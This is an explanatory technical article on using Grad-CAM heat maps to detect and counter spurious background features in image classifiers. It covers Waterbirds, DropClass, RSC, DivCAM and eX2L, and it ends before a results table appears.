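# Using Grad-CAM to separate intended from spurious features in neural networks

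## Spurious features, Grad-CAM and the idea of training on explanations

An image classifier is a neural network that learns from labelled pictures to label new ones. Ordinary training does not ensure that it uses the feature its designer intended. A network that should recognise waterbirds by their shape (the intended feature) can instead learn to recognise the water behind them. The water is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A decision rule that relies on such a feature is a shortcut. Grad-CAM, a method from 2016, draws a heat map of the image regions that contribute to a network's answer, and its inventors used it to spot shortcuts in networks they had already trained. Later methods compute such maps during training and penalise the network when the maps highlight the wrong regions. These methods assume that a network whose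 map has moved to the bird has also started to base its answer on the bird.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds to study this failure under controlled conditions. They took photographs from the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 collection, which includes the exact outline of each bird. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto either a water background (an ocean or lake) or a land background (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background and 5% have the opposite one.

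The images fall into four groups, one for each combination of label and background. In general, a group contains all examples that share a label and a value of the confounder, the labelled attribute that carries the spurious feature. Here the confounder is the type of background. The groups differ greatly in size, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. For validation and testing, Sagawa and colleagues split each class equally between land and water backgrounds, so that the rare combinations had enough images for a stable measurement.

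Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss over the training examples and does not correct for shortcuts. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with ERM. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group it classified least accurately, was 60.0%.

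Average accuracy hides the failure because it weights each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training set, and waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set. A model that misclassified 40% of the test images of waterbirds on land would lose less than half a percentage point of average accuracy.

The training loss also does little to discourage reliance on the background. A rule that uses only the background is right on 95% of the training images, so correcting its errors on the rest lowers the average loss only slightly. A large network can fit these exceptions too, and the ResNet-50 classified every training image correctly in all four groups, but what it learned from the few exceptions generalized poorly to new ones. When a strong penalty on large weights kept the network from fitting every image, ERM did poorly on the rare images even in training. Worst-group accuracy was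 then 35.7% on the training set and 21.3% on the test set, while average test accuracy stayed at 95.7%. After a single pass through the data, worst-group test accuracy was 6.7%. These results explain why a network can rely on the background and still have a low average loss, but not why it would learn the background more readily than the bird.

They also show how much the ERM figure depends on the training recipe. In an honours thesis at Brown University, *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification*, Yang (2026) measured a worst-group accuracy of 71.2% for ERM at the same 95% correlation. A method's gain over ERM therefore means little without details of how the baseline was trained.

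If the group of every training image is labelled, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) addresses the problem directly by minimising the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. With the strong weight penalty, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6%, against 21.3% for ERM under the same penalty.

### Why the data alone cannot identify the intended feature

Suppose the exceptions disappear, so that every waterbird sits on water and every landbird on land. The same images and labels would then serve just as well for a task of telling water from land. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes this point to motivate SupER, a method that uses a vision-language model to help separate intended features from spurious ones. A network that learned the background would have learned a task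 that fits the data as well as the one the designer wanted.

Yang also trained on this version. ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 71.2% to 40.3%, which is worse than random guessing. Automatic Feature Reweighting, which retrains the last layer with extra weight on the images an ERM model predicts poorly, fell further, from 90.4% at the 95% correlation to 38.4% at the perfect correlation, because there were no longer any exceptions to reweight.

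A few exceptions generally do not settle the question. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with an example small enough to check by hand. The label is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and there are two binary features. One agrees with the label 75% of the time and the other 85%, independently of each other once the label is known. Both features match the label in 63.75% of cases (0.75 × 0.85), only the weaker one in 11.25%, only the stronger one in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%.

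Two worlds produce exactly these frequencies. In one, the weaker feature is intended and determines the label with 25% noise, while the stronger feature follows the label, agreeing with it 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. In the second world, the stronger feature is intended and determines the label with 15% noise, while the weaker feature follows the label, with 80% agreement in one half and 70% in the other. In both worlds, pooling the halves gives 75% agreement with the label for the weaker feature and 85% for the stronger. We therefore cannot tell the two worlds apart from pooled data, however much we have, and a model that relies on the intended feature in one world relies on the spurious feature in the other. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the spurious features have some association with the label, a different assignment of intended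 and spurious features generates the same distribution of inputs and labels.

They then tested this on coloured handwritten digits, with shape as the weaker feature and colour as the stronger one. Shape was the intended feature in one dataset and colour in the other, and the training frequencies were the same in both. At test time, the spurious feature matched the label in only 10% of cases.

| Method | Extra information | Test accuracy, shape intended | Test accuracy, colour intended |
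|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | none | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |

ERM relied on colour both times, since colour is the better predictor in training. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) treats the feature that an initial ERM model relies on as the spurious one. That assumption worked on the first dataset and failed badly on the second. Only invariant risk minimisation (IRM) did well on both, and only IRM was given the training data divided into environments, which are batches in which the spurious correlation has different strengths. EIIL did well on the first dataset because its built-in preference happened to fit, so that result alone does not show that EIIL can find intended features unaided.

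Environment labels help only if the environments differ in the right way. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear model with Gaussian variables and measures how differently the environments shift the spurious features. If the environments do not shift these features at all, the intended features can stay unidentifiable even with unlimited data, and a few sharply different environments can help more than many similar ones. Even an identifiable feature may be impractical to find. The paper constructs cases in which exhaustive search would find the intended feature from a moderate number of samples, but no efficient algorithm would if an unproven hardness assumption holds.

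Every method for removing shortcuts must therefore use information beyond the pairs of images and labels. This can be group labels, a mask (a marking of the image region the model should use), a text description of the object, or an assumption built into the algorithm. The information can also enter through the choice of a method's settings. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced across backgrounds, and Sagawa and colleagues stress that a validation set split off from skewed training data would not be. Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy on the balanced set uses group labels, even if training used none.

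### How Grad-CAM computes a heat map

Attribution maps offer a way to supply information about where the intended feature is. An attribution map scores each part of an input, or of a layer inside the network, by its estimated contribution to an output. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes these scores from a convolutional layer, usually the last one.

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that are large wherever the filter's pattern occurs. We write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$. The last convolutional layer suits Grad-CAM because its filters respond to fairly abstract patterns, such as parts of objects, and its feature maps still record where in the image those patterns occur. The fully connected layers that often follow lose this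 spatial information.

Let $y^c$ be the network's score for class $c$, taken before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. Grad-CAM first computes the gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ for every cell of every feature map: how much the class score would change if that activation rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each map, which gives one weight per map:

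$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The weight estimates how strongly the whole feature map matters to class $c$. Selvaraju and colleagues describe it as a partial linearisation of everything in the network after the chosen layer. Next comes a sum of the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and a ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

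$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU removes negative cells, which probably belong to other objects in the picture, so that the map shows only evidence for the class. In the original experiments, using the maps to locate objects in ImageNet photographs gave an error rate of about 60% with the ReLU and 75% without it. The map is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells for the networks in those experiments, which software enlarges and lays over the image.

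A toy network with two feature maps of four cells each makes the steps concrete. Map 1 responds to the bird, which sits in the top left corner. Map 2 responds to water, which fills the bottom row:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The last layer, or head, averages each map and multiplies the averages by 2 and 4. Both averages are 1, so the score for "waterbird" is 2 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 6. Raising any cell of map 1 by one unit raises that map's average by a quarter and the score by 2/4 = 0.5, so every gradient in map 1 is 0.5. In map 2 every gradient is 4/4 = 1. Averaging equal numbers changes nothing, and the Grad-CAM weights are 0.5 and 1. The heat map is

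$$0.5\,A^1 + 1\,A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and the ReLU leaves it as it is. Its cells add up to 6, the class score. Four of the six units lie on the water, so two thirds of the evidence for "waterbird" comes from the background.

For a head that averages and then weights, the Grad-CAM weight is always the head's weight divided by the number of cells. The main text of the original article omits this division, but the appendix includes it. The factor doesn't affect the displayed map because the software rescales it. The cells add up to the score only if the head has no constant term and the ReLU removes nothing. If the head multiplied the water average by −4, the score would be −2, but the ReLU would erase the water cells and leave heat only on the bird.

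Setting the water feature map to zero lowers the score from 6 to 2, a drop of exactly the four units that the heat map assigns to water. The toy map therefore passes this test of fidelity, the degree to which an attribution map reflects what actually changes the model's output. Only a third of its heat is on the bird, however, so it scores poorly on plausibility, which is how well a map agrees with the region that people consider relevant. A tool for finding shortcuts should be able to produce maps like this one, which are faithful but implausible.

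In a real network the layers after the feature maps may be far from linear, so the fidelity of Grad-CAM has to be measured. Selvaraju and colleagues compared their maps with occlusion maps, which they made by covering one patch of an image at a time and recording the change in the score. Over 2,510 photographs the rank correlation was 0.254, a loose agreement given that 1 is perfect. Class activation mapping (CAM), the older method that Grad-CAM generalises, reached 0.208.

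### From inspecting maps to training on them

In the original Grad-CAM article, Selvaraju and colleagues already used the method to diagnose a shortcut, which they then corrected with better data. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 image-search results for each class. The heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles because 78% of the doctors in the images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The team added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the class sizes fixed, and accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

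Attribution-guided training, also called explanation-guided learning, makes the map part of the cure. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, give its classical form as a sum of two losses:

$$\min\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}\big(f(X),Y\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}}\big(\xi(f,X,Y),\tilde E\big)$$

The prediction loss compares the predictions of the model $f$ on the images $X$ with the labels $Y$, as in ERM. The function $\xi$ produces an attribution map, and the explanation loss measures how far that map is from a target $\tilde E$, often a mask or a bounding box, which supplies the outside information. The number $\lambda$ weights the explanation loss relative to the prediction loss. When $\lambda$ is zero, the formula reduces to ERM. When it is very large, the network may learn to produce maps close to the target but make less accurate predictions.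 Yang's thesis uses the same form, with maps from a vision-language model as the target.

In the toy network, a simple explanation loss would be the share of heat on the water, currently two thirds. Training lowers a loss by following its gradient with respect to the network's parameters, so $\xi$ has to be differentiable, meaning the software must be able to compute how a small change in each parameter alters the heat map. The parameters affect a Grad-CAM map through both the activations $A^k$ and the weights $\alpha_k^c$. Since the weights are themselves gradients, differentiating them means taking the derivative of a derivative, which adds considerable computation to each training step.

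Detaching the weights, which means treating them as fixed numbers when computing the update, reduces the computation. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) describes doing this in a method that pushes a classifier's heat map away from that of a second network trained to recognise the confounder. CAM avoids the issue because its formula contains the head's weights directly and needs only first derivatives. Detaching the entire heat map would make the explanation loss a constant, so it would have no effect on training.

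The choice affects what the network can learn. Suppose training brings the heat on the water down from four units to one. With the full derivative, it can do this by cutting the head's weight for water from 4 to 1. It can also leave the head alone and shrink the water activations from 2 to 0.5, and with detached weights the explanation loss pushes only towards changes of this sort. Both changes end in the same heat map,

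$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

with the same class score of 3 and the same third of the heat on water. The representation, meaning the internal activations from which the last layer computes its answer, differs fourfold in the strength of its water signal. In neither case has the water gone. A new head trained on the same activations could give it a large weight again.

In both cases, the decision has changed along with the map, since the water now contributes one unit to the score instead of four. They change together because the toy map is perfectly faithful, which a real map isn't guaranteed to be. An explanation loss with a mask as its target rewards only plausibility. Dembinsky and colleagues write in their review of earlier work that better plausibility should improve predictions only to the extent that the map is also faithful. In their own controlled comparison, training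 on maps improved the maps much more consistently than the behaviour.

### Three meanings of disentanglement

Papers in this field often describe their goal as disentanglement, which means arranging a representation so that different factors are encoded in parts that one can use or remove separately. In practice, they use the word for three different achievements.

In the oldest, statistical sense, the representation consists of latent variables, numbers that the network infers from the image, which should be independent of one another, so that the value of one carries no information about the rest. SupER, for instance, uses a β-VAE, which compresses an image into latent variables and reconstructs the image from them, while a penalty of strength β pulls the variables towards independent standard normal distributions. The Waterbirds training images conflict with this requirement because bird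 type and background go together 95% of the time. If one latent variable determined the type of bird and another, independent of it, determined the background, then bird type and background would have to be independent in those images too.

Medina and colleagues want the label classifier and the confounder classifier to use disjoint regions of the image. They call this "functional disentanglement" and present it as a weaker substitute for statistical independence. It suits images where the two features are in different places, such as a bird in front of a lake. It cannot help with the coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels, because a network relying on either one could produce a heat map that covers the digit perfectly.

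In a third sense, two features are disentangled if one can delete the part of the representation that carries one of them without impairing the other. The toy network meets this definition, since setting map 2 to zero removes the water and leaves the bird's two units of evidence unchanged. SupER is meant to achieve something similar by training separate classifiers on two blocks of its representation and discarding one classifier at test time.

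None of these guarantees the others. The toy network's two maps are separately removable and occupy different cells, but they are far from independent, because their activations would rise and fall together over a training set like that of Waterbirds. Features can also be independent without being separately removable. Take two independent standard normal variables, $b$ for the bird and $w$ for the background, and replace them with $(b+w)/\sqrt2$ and $(b-w)/\sqrt2$. The new variables are again independent and standard normal, but each is an even mixture of bird and background, so deleting either one damages both. Disjoint heat maps can come from two separate networks, as they do in eX2L. They do not show which activations in the label network carry the background, or whether any set of them could be removed without also removing the bird.

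## Early methods that drop or mask features by their Grad-CAM scores

Explanation losses change a network by penalising its heat maps. Two methods from 2021, DropClass and DivCAM, instead use Grad-CAM scores to choose which activations to remove during training, so the network must predict without them. DropClass removes the activations that support a randomly chosen class, while DivCAM removes those that most strongly support the correct class.

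### DropClass and the dependence between classes

*Learning Debiased and Disentangled Representations for Semantic Segmentation* (Chu, Kim and Han, 2021) introduces DropClass, a method for networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. In this task, one class can be a spurious feature for another. The motorcycles in Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, always appear near a road, so a network can use the road as evidence for the motorcycle and then outline the motorcycle badly where there is no road. This problem is most likely to affect rare classes such as motorcycles, which make up 0.1% of the pixels in Cityscapes, compared with 36.9% for roads.

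DropClass scores every activation $A_{ijk}$, at row $i$, column $j$ and channel $k$, by its average effect on the scores $\hat y_{uvc}$ for class $c$ over all $h \times w$ pixels $(u,v)$. It then multiplies the activations by these scores, element by element, and applies a ReLU:

$$S^c_{ijk}=\frac{1}{hw}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial \hat y_{uvc}}{\partial A_{ijk}},\qquad A^c=\mathrm{ReLU}(A\odot S^c)$$

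Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight and sums the weighted maps. DropClass keeps one score per element and does not sum over the channels, so the class-specific map $A^c$ has the same shape as $A$ and can replace it in the network.

At each training step, the method drops one class at random and averages the maps of the other classes. This average passes through an extra convolutional layer to the classifier, and the loss excludes the dropped class's pixels. When the dropped class is "road", the network has to find motorcycles without the road's map.

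Some information about the road survives, because an activation can count towards several classes. For example, an activation of 3 with a score of 2 for "road" and 1 for "motorcycle" puts 6 into the road's map and 3 into the motorcycle's. Dropping the road's map removes the 6, but the classifier could still detect the road from the 3. Chu and colleagues therefore add a suppression loss, which is the average probability that the network gives the dropped class across all pixels. To lower this loss, the network has to remove traces of the road from the other classes' maps. This is disentanglement in the sense that one can delete each part separately.

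The class scores and their gradients are poor early in training, so the method starts with the ordinary loss and gradually shifts to the loss on the reduced features. As it does, the probability of dropping a class rises from 0 to 1. Chu and colleagues also avoid most of the computation by using a last layer that classifies each cell from its own channels. The gradient is then the classifier's weight, as in CAM, so an activation's score no longer depends on the image or the position.

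They trained the same networks with and without DropClass on the 2,975 Cityscapes training images and compared their intersection over union (IoU), averaged over the classes. IoU is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover.

| Network | 19 classes, ordinary | 19 classes, DropClass | 9 rarest, ordinary | 9 rarest, DropClass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
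| HRNet-W18-v1 | 69.3 | 70.7 | 58.1 | 59.7 |
| HRNet-W18-v2 | 75.1 | 76.6 | 67.1 | 69.5 |
| DeepLabV3 | 67.2 | 67.7 | 55.9 | 57.0 |

The gains are small, and the published comparison omits the variation between training runs, so the half-point gain on DeepLabV3 may be noise. Deleting features does seem to matter. Ignoring the labels of a random class without changing the features gave 69.2 on the first network, slightly below ordinary training, while DropClass without the suppression loss reached 70.2.

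Chu and colleagues also tested how much the networks depended on context by erasing a different class from each of 19 copies of the validation set. For each class, they averaged the IoU over the three erasures that had lowered the ordinary network's score most. The ordinary network's IoU fell from 77.0 to 68.9 and the DropClass network's from 78.0 to 70.9, so most of the dependence remained. With DropClass, IoU fell by 18.1 points instead of 22.7 for motorcycles, but by 6.0 instead of 4.6 for trucks. This test is better evidence than a heat map because it measures how predictions change when the context is removed. It somewhat favours DropClass, though, because the erasures were chosen for their effect on the ordinary network.

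Some of that dependence is legitimate. Cityscapes defines a "rider" as someone on a bicycle or motorcycle, so a network that ignored the vehicle would lose an intended feature. DropClass treats all classes alike, so it cannot distinguish the intended use of a bicycle to recognize a rider from the spurious use of the road to recognize a motorcycle.

### Representation Self-Challenging

DivCAM builds on Representation Self-Challenging (RSC), an earlier method for domain generalisation. In this task, a network is trained on several kinds of images, called domains, and then classifies images from a domain that was absent from training. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed RSC in *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*. It mutes the features that currently contribute most to the network's predictions. They compare this to asking a child who tells cats from dogs by the cats'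 chubby faces to name other differences.

RSC computes the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to the activations of the last convolutional layer. Its spatial form averages the gradients over the channels and zeroes all activations in the cells with the highest averages. Its channel form averages the gradients over the cells and zeroes the feature maps with the highest averages. The network then updates its parameters using the remaining activations. Huang and colleagues zeroed a third of the cells or maps for a third of the images in each batch, and zeroed nothing at test time.

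On PACS, a dataset of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, they trained on three domains and tested on the fourth. The average accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 79.94% to 85.15%, and accuracy on sketches rose from 70.59% to 80.85%. Muting at random gave an average of 81.22%, and muting the largest activations gave 82.91%, so choosing features by gradient contributed to the gain. However, they picked the muting percentages by comparing accuracies on the same test domains, which biases the final figures upward.

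The theoretical argument for RSC assumes that some features predict the label in every domain and that one classifier is optimal across all domains. It neither assumes nor shows that the muted features are spurious. *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and the Integrated Effect* (2022) describes RSC as assuming that learning all features, instead of only the most discriminative, helps on new domains.

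### DivCAM and the masking of the hottest regions

In a 2021 master's thesis at the University of Tübingen, *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification*, Schmidt pointed out that the averaged gradients in the channel form of RSC are the Grad-CAM weights for the correct class. RSC ranks features by these weights alone, without the activations that Grad-CAM multiplies them by.

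Leaving out the activations matters in the toy network of the previous section. The spatial form of RSC would average the gradients of 0.5 and 1 to 0.75 in every cell, so the bird's cell and an empty cell would get the same score. Grad-CAM includes the activations, so its map does not highlight the empty cell. Schmidt notes that the spatial form of RSC makes no sense in a standard ResNet, which, like the toy network, averages over the cells before its last layer, and that RSC's official code avoids this problem by taking the gradients from an earlier layer.

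DivCAM computes the Grad-CAM map for the correct class and zeroes every channel in the highest-scoring cells. It does this only for the images that the network already classifies most confidently, because masking every image from the start would prevent the network from learning any useful features. A variant, DivCAM-S, masks more images as training proceeds. In one of Schmidt's examples, the Grad-CAM map for an elephant highlights mainly the trunk at first and later covers the overall shape.

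Schmidt first tested the method on PACS with a ResNet-18. DivCAM-S reached 84.10%, while RSC's official code averaged 83.12% over five runs, two points below RSC's published figure. Schmidt then used the larger ResNet-50 in DomainBed, a benchmark framework that tunes every method by the same procedure.

| Method | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
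| ERM | 85.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 63.3% |
| RSC | 85.2% | 65.5% | 46.6% | 62.7% |
| DivCAM-S | 85.4% | 65.2% | 48.0% | 63.4% |

The advantage over ERM disappears under these conditions. Huang and colleagues had reported that RSC raised accuracy on PACS from 83.29% to 87.83% with a ResNet-50, but RSC did slightly worse than ERM in DomainBed. DivCAM-S gained most on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four camera locations, where the backgrounds make shortcuts likely. But when Schmidt chose the settings with limited access to the test location, DivCAM-S scored below ERM on this dataset too (51.3% against 53.0%). Schmidt also found that tuning the learning-rate schedule often helped more than choosing a better algorithm.

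Improving the maps did not reliably help either. Schmidt added two techniques from object localisation research that make class activation maps better cover the relevant parts of an image. When settings were chosen on the training domains, the accuracy of DivCAM-S on PACS fell from 85.4% to 84.0% with one technique and 83.8% with the other. When settings were chosen with access to the test domain, one of the techniques raised accuracy slightly, from 87.2% to 87.6%. A map that locates the object more accurately also makes the mask cover the object more accurately, and hiding the object may be a mistake.

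### When masking removes the shortcut and when it removes the object

DropClass is designed to make the evidence for one class independent of the evidence for others, while RSC and DivCAM are meant to diversify the evidence for a single class. Neither approach selects the intended feature. A small calculation shows why diversifying the evidence can help or harm.

Let a classifier add up two cues. The bird cue is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird and always matches the label. The background cue is +1 for water and −1 for land and matches the label in 95% of the training images, as in Waterbirds. The score is

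$$s=w_b\,b+w_g\,g$$

and a positive score means "waterbird".

Suppose ordinary training has produced $w_b=1$ and $w_g=3$. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the classifier gets it wrong. In the 95% of images with a matching background, the background is the strongest evidence for the correct class, so masking sets $g$ to zero. The training step can then lower the loss only by raising $w_b$. In the other 5%, the background counts against the correct class, so the mask covers the bird instead, and training on the misleading background pushes $w_g$ down. Once $w_b$ exceeds $w_g$, the classifier gets waterbirds on land right, although the background still affects the score.

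If the classifier starts out using only the bird, with $w_b=4$ and $w_g=0$, the mask covers the bird in every image and leaves the background as the only evidence. Under the usual logistic loss, the best weight for a cue that is right 95% of the time is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. Training with the mask therefore teaches the classifier the background shortcut by raising $w_g$ towards 2.94, while $w_b$ stays at 4 because the masked bird cue is zero. A waterbird on land still gets a positive score, 4 − 2.94 = 1.06. But if a branch hides part of the bird and halves the bird cue, the score is 2 − 2.94 = −0.94, and the classifier makes an error it would not have made before this training.

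RSC and DivCAM mask only some of the images, and the unmasked ones would limit this damage. Whether masking helps or harms still depends on which cue the network relied on first. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) examined that preference with images made of two halves, one carrying the intended feature and the other a spurious feature that matched the label perfectly. When the spurious feature was harder to learn, a ResNet-18 stayed above 98% accuracy after the experimenters blanked out the spurious half. When it was easier, accuracy generally fell to about 50%, which is chance. Masking the strongest cue is therefore sensible when the spurious feature is easier to learn, but risky when it is harder, because the network already relies on the intended feature.

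EIIL relied on a similar assumption for the coloured digits. DivCAM has a further difficulty with such images because it deletes all channels in a cell and so cannot hide a digit's colour while leaving its shape.

Schmidt contrasts DivCAM with a method by Zunino and colleagues that uses object outlines to direct the network to the relevant region. DivCAM does not use outlines, which saves the work of drawing them but means it lacks the information they contain.

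### What later work kept

*MaskTune* (2022) also masks features, but only at the end of training. It first trains a network with ERM, then uses a variant of Grad-CAM to find and mask the most influential parts of each input image. The network then trains on these masked images for a single epoch at a low learning rate. Training for longer or at a higher learning rate made it lose the discriminative features it had learned with ERM.

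*Dual-stream Feature Augmentation for Domain Generalization* (2024) replaced attribution scores with a mask that a second network learns. The mask divides the features into "superior" and "inferior" dimensions, each with its own classifier. Training adjusts the mask to make the inferior dimensions as useless for classification as possible. The method selects features by how well they predict the label, so a background that matched the label in all the training domains could end up among the superior ones.

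Unlike DropClass, neither method deletes one class at a time. *MaskTune* and RSC both assume that a network's strongest evidence is the most likely to be spurious. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) makes a related assumption without using Grad-CAM. It reports that its method performs best when the training data contain a strong spurious signal, and leaves the case of several spurious features to future research. That case is also difficult for masking, because hiding the strongest shortcut may only lead the network to use the next one.

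## Pushing the classifier's heat map away from the confounder's

DropClass, RSC and DivCAM remove activations without any information about which features are spurious. eX2L, which Medina and colleagues introduced in May 2026, gets this information from a confounder label, such as "land" or "water", on every training image. A confounder network learns to predict the background, and its heat map replaces a hand-drawn mask of the background. A separate label network learns the actual task, and training penalises it when its heat map resembles the confounder network's.

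### Two networks and one penalty

For an image $x$ with label $y$ and confounder value $c$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)+\lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}(x,c;\phi)+\lambda_{\text{sim}}\,S(L^y,L^c)$$

The label network has parameters $\theta$ and the confounder network has parameters $\phi$. The first two terms are their ordinary classification losses. The last term is an explanation loss that pushes the label network's Grad-CAM map for the correct label, $L^y$, away from the confounder network's map for the correct confounder value, $L^c$. In this term, $S$ measures the similarity between the two maps.

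Medina and colleagues compute both maps from the last convolutional block and rescale each so that its lowest cell is 0 and its highest is 1. They detach the Grad-CAM weights, so the penalty acts only through the activations. One sentence about the experimental setup describes the entire heat maps as detached, which would disable the penalty, but in the method section and a code excerpt in the appendix, only the gradients are detached. Training two networks nearly doubles the time per epoch, from 207 to 404 seconds in the hardest experiment.

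They chose Grad-CAM because its maps change when the network's parameters change, whereas some methods based on input gradients mostly trace the edges in the image. This sensitivity to the parameters is necessary for a map to be faithful, but not sufficient.

The rescaling prevents the label network from lowering the penalty by shrinking all its activations equally, but it also lets the network lower the penalty by increasing the intended feature's activation and leaving the confounder's unchanged. The toy network's heat map has a 2 in the bird's cell and in each of the two water cells, and rescaling turns these into 1s. If training quadruples the bird's activation, the bird's cell rises to 8, and rescaling gives 1 for the bird and 0.25 for each water cell. The map now overlaps less with the confounder's, and the decision depends more on the bird. But the water still adds four units to the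 score, and its signal in the representation is as strong as before.

The penalty also updates the confounder network, so the two maps can separate without any change in the label network. For example, the confounder network could recognise a lake from one corner of the picture while the label network still uses the rest of the lake. The confounder network needs some part of the lake to keep its classification loss low, but one corner may be enough.

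The penalty also does not determine which network uses which feature. If every waterbird were on water and every landbird on land, the label and the confounder would match on every image, so the two networks would have identical tasks. The loss could be just as low if the label network used the background and the confounder network used the bird. eX2L therefore also needs data that ties each network to its own feature, such as images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water.

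### What the similarity functions reward

Medina and colleagues tried eleven similarity functions in preliminary runs and kept five for the full experiments. Cosine similarity and soft Dice measure how much the heat in the two maps overlaps. Negative mean absolute error (MAE) is the average absolute difference between corresponding cells, with the sign reversed. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of the maps, and the Jensen-Shannon distance compares them as probability distributions.

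These functions can assign low penalties to different maps. Suppose the confounder network's map is 1 in the toy image's two water cells and 0 in the other two, one of which contains the bird. Lower values in the table mean a lower penalty.

| Label network's rescaled map | Cosine | Soft Dice | Negative MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird 1, water 1 | 0.82 | 0.80 | −0.25 |
| Bird 1, water 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.29 | −0.63 |
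| Bird 1, water 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Bird 1, water 0, empty cell 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Cosine similarity and soft Dice reach their minimum once the overlap is gone. Negative MAE falls further when heat spreads to the empty cell, because it rewards the label network for highlighting everything that the confounder network doesn't. Medina and colleagues suggest that MAE works well because it penalises overlap strictly, cell by cell. However, it also rewards heat on an empty cell, so it does not specifically reward a map of the bird.

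### Balancing the groups

eX2L also changes how training selects images. Ordinary random sampling reproduces the proportions of the training set, while group-balanced sampling draws every group that occurs in the training set equally often. With balanced sampling on Waterbirds, half of the waterbirds in an average batch are on water and half are on land, and the same is true of the landbirds. A rule that uses only the background is then right half the time, no better than guessing.

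Balanced sampling is therefore itself a remedy for shortcuts, and it requires the same confounder labels as the map penalty. Medina and colleagues call it critical for eX2L. They trained the ERM baseline with random sampling and the group DRO baseline with balanced sampling.

### Spawrious and its hardest setting

eX2L's largest gain was on Spawrious, a set of about 152,000 artificial photographs of dogs. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated them with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and used an image-captioning model to discard pictures without a visible dog. The labels are four breeds, and the confounder is the background, which is one of six types.

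In the "one-to-one" settings, each breed has its own background in 97% of the images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The rest have a background that all four breeds share. At test time, each breed appears on a background it never had in training.

The "many-to-many" settings link pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds. In the hardest one, the combinations are as follows.

| Breed | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test |
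|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | beach | snow | desert or mountain |
| Dachshund | beach | snow | desert or mountain |
| Labrador | mountain | desert | beach or snow |
| Corgi | mountain | desert | beach or snow |

A network can use the background to narrow the answer to two breeds and the dog's appearance to choose between them. This shortcut classifies every training image correctly and every test image incorrectly. Group-balanced sampling cannot discourage it, because the eight training groups are already equal in size and none of them contains a swapped combination. Group DRO cannot discourage it either, because it can only give more weight to groups present in the training data.

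Another baseline, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), uses environment labels. It has a shared feature extractor, a label classifier and an environment classifier. Training reverses the environment classifier's gradient before it reaches the feature extractor, which therefore learns features that make the environments hard to tell apart. In the hardest setting, this discourages features that separate beach and mountain, in one environment, from snow and desert, in the other. The shortcut instead separates beach and snow from mountain and desert. Because this distinction splits each environment in half, it doesn't help predict the environment, and the reversed gradient doesn't discourage it.

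eX2L does have a way to target the shortcut. To tell a bulldog from a dachshund, the label network has to use the dog, because both breeds have the same backgrounds. The confounder network has to use the background to tell beach from snow, because both occur with the same breeds. If the penalty keeps the two maps apart, it could push the label network to use the dog for the remaining distinction too. The breeds and backgrounds within each pair thus provide the tie that a perfectly correlated Waterbirds would lack.

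### Results

Medina and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They tuned each method with 20 random trials and ran the chosen settings with three random seeds. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over the seeds. "Easy" is the easiest one-to-one setting of Spawrious, and "hardest" is the hardest many-to-many setting.

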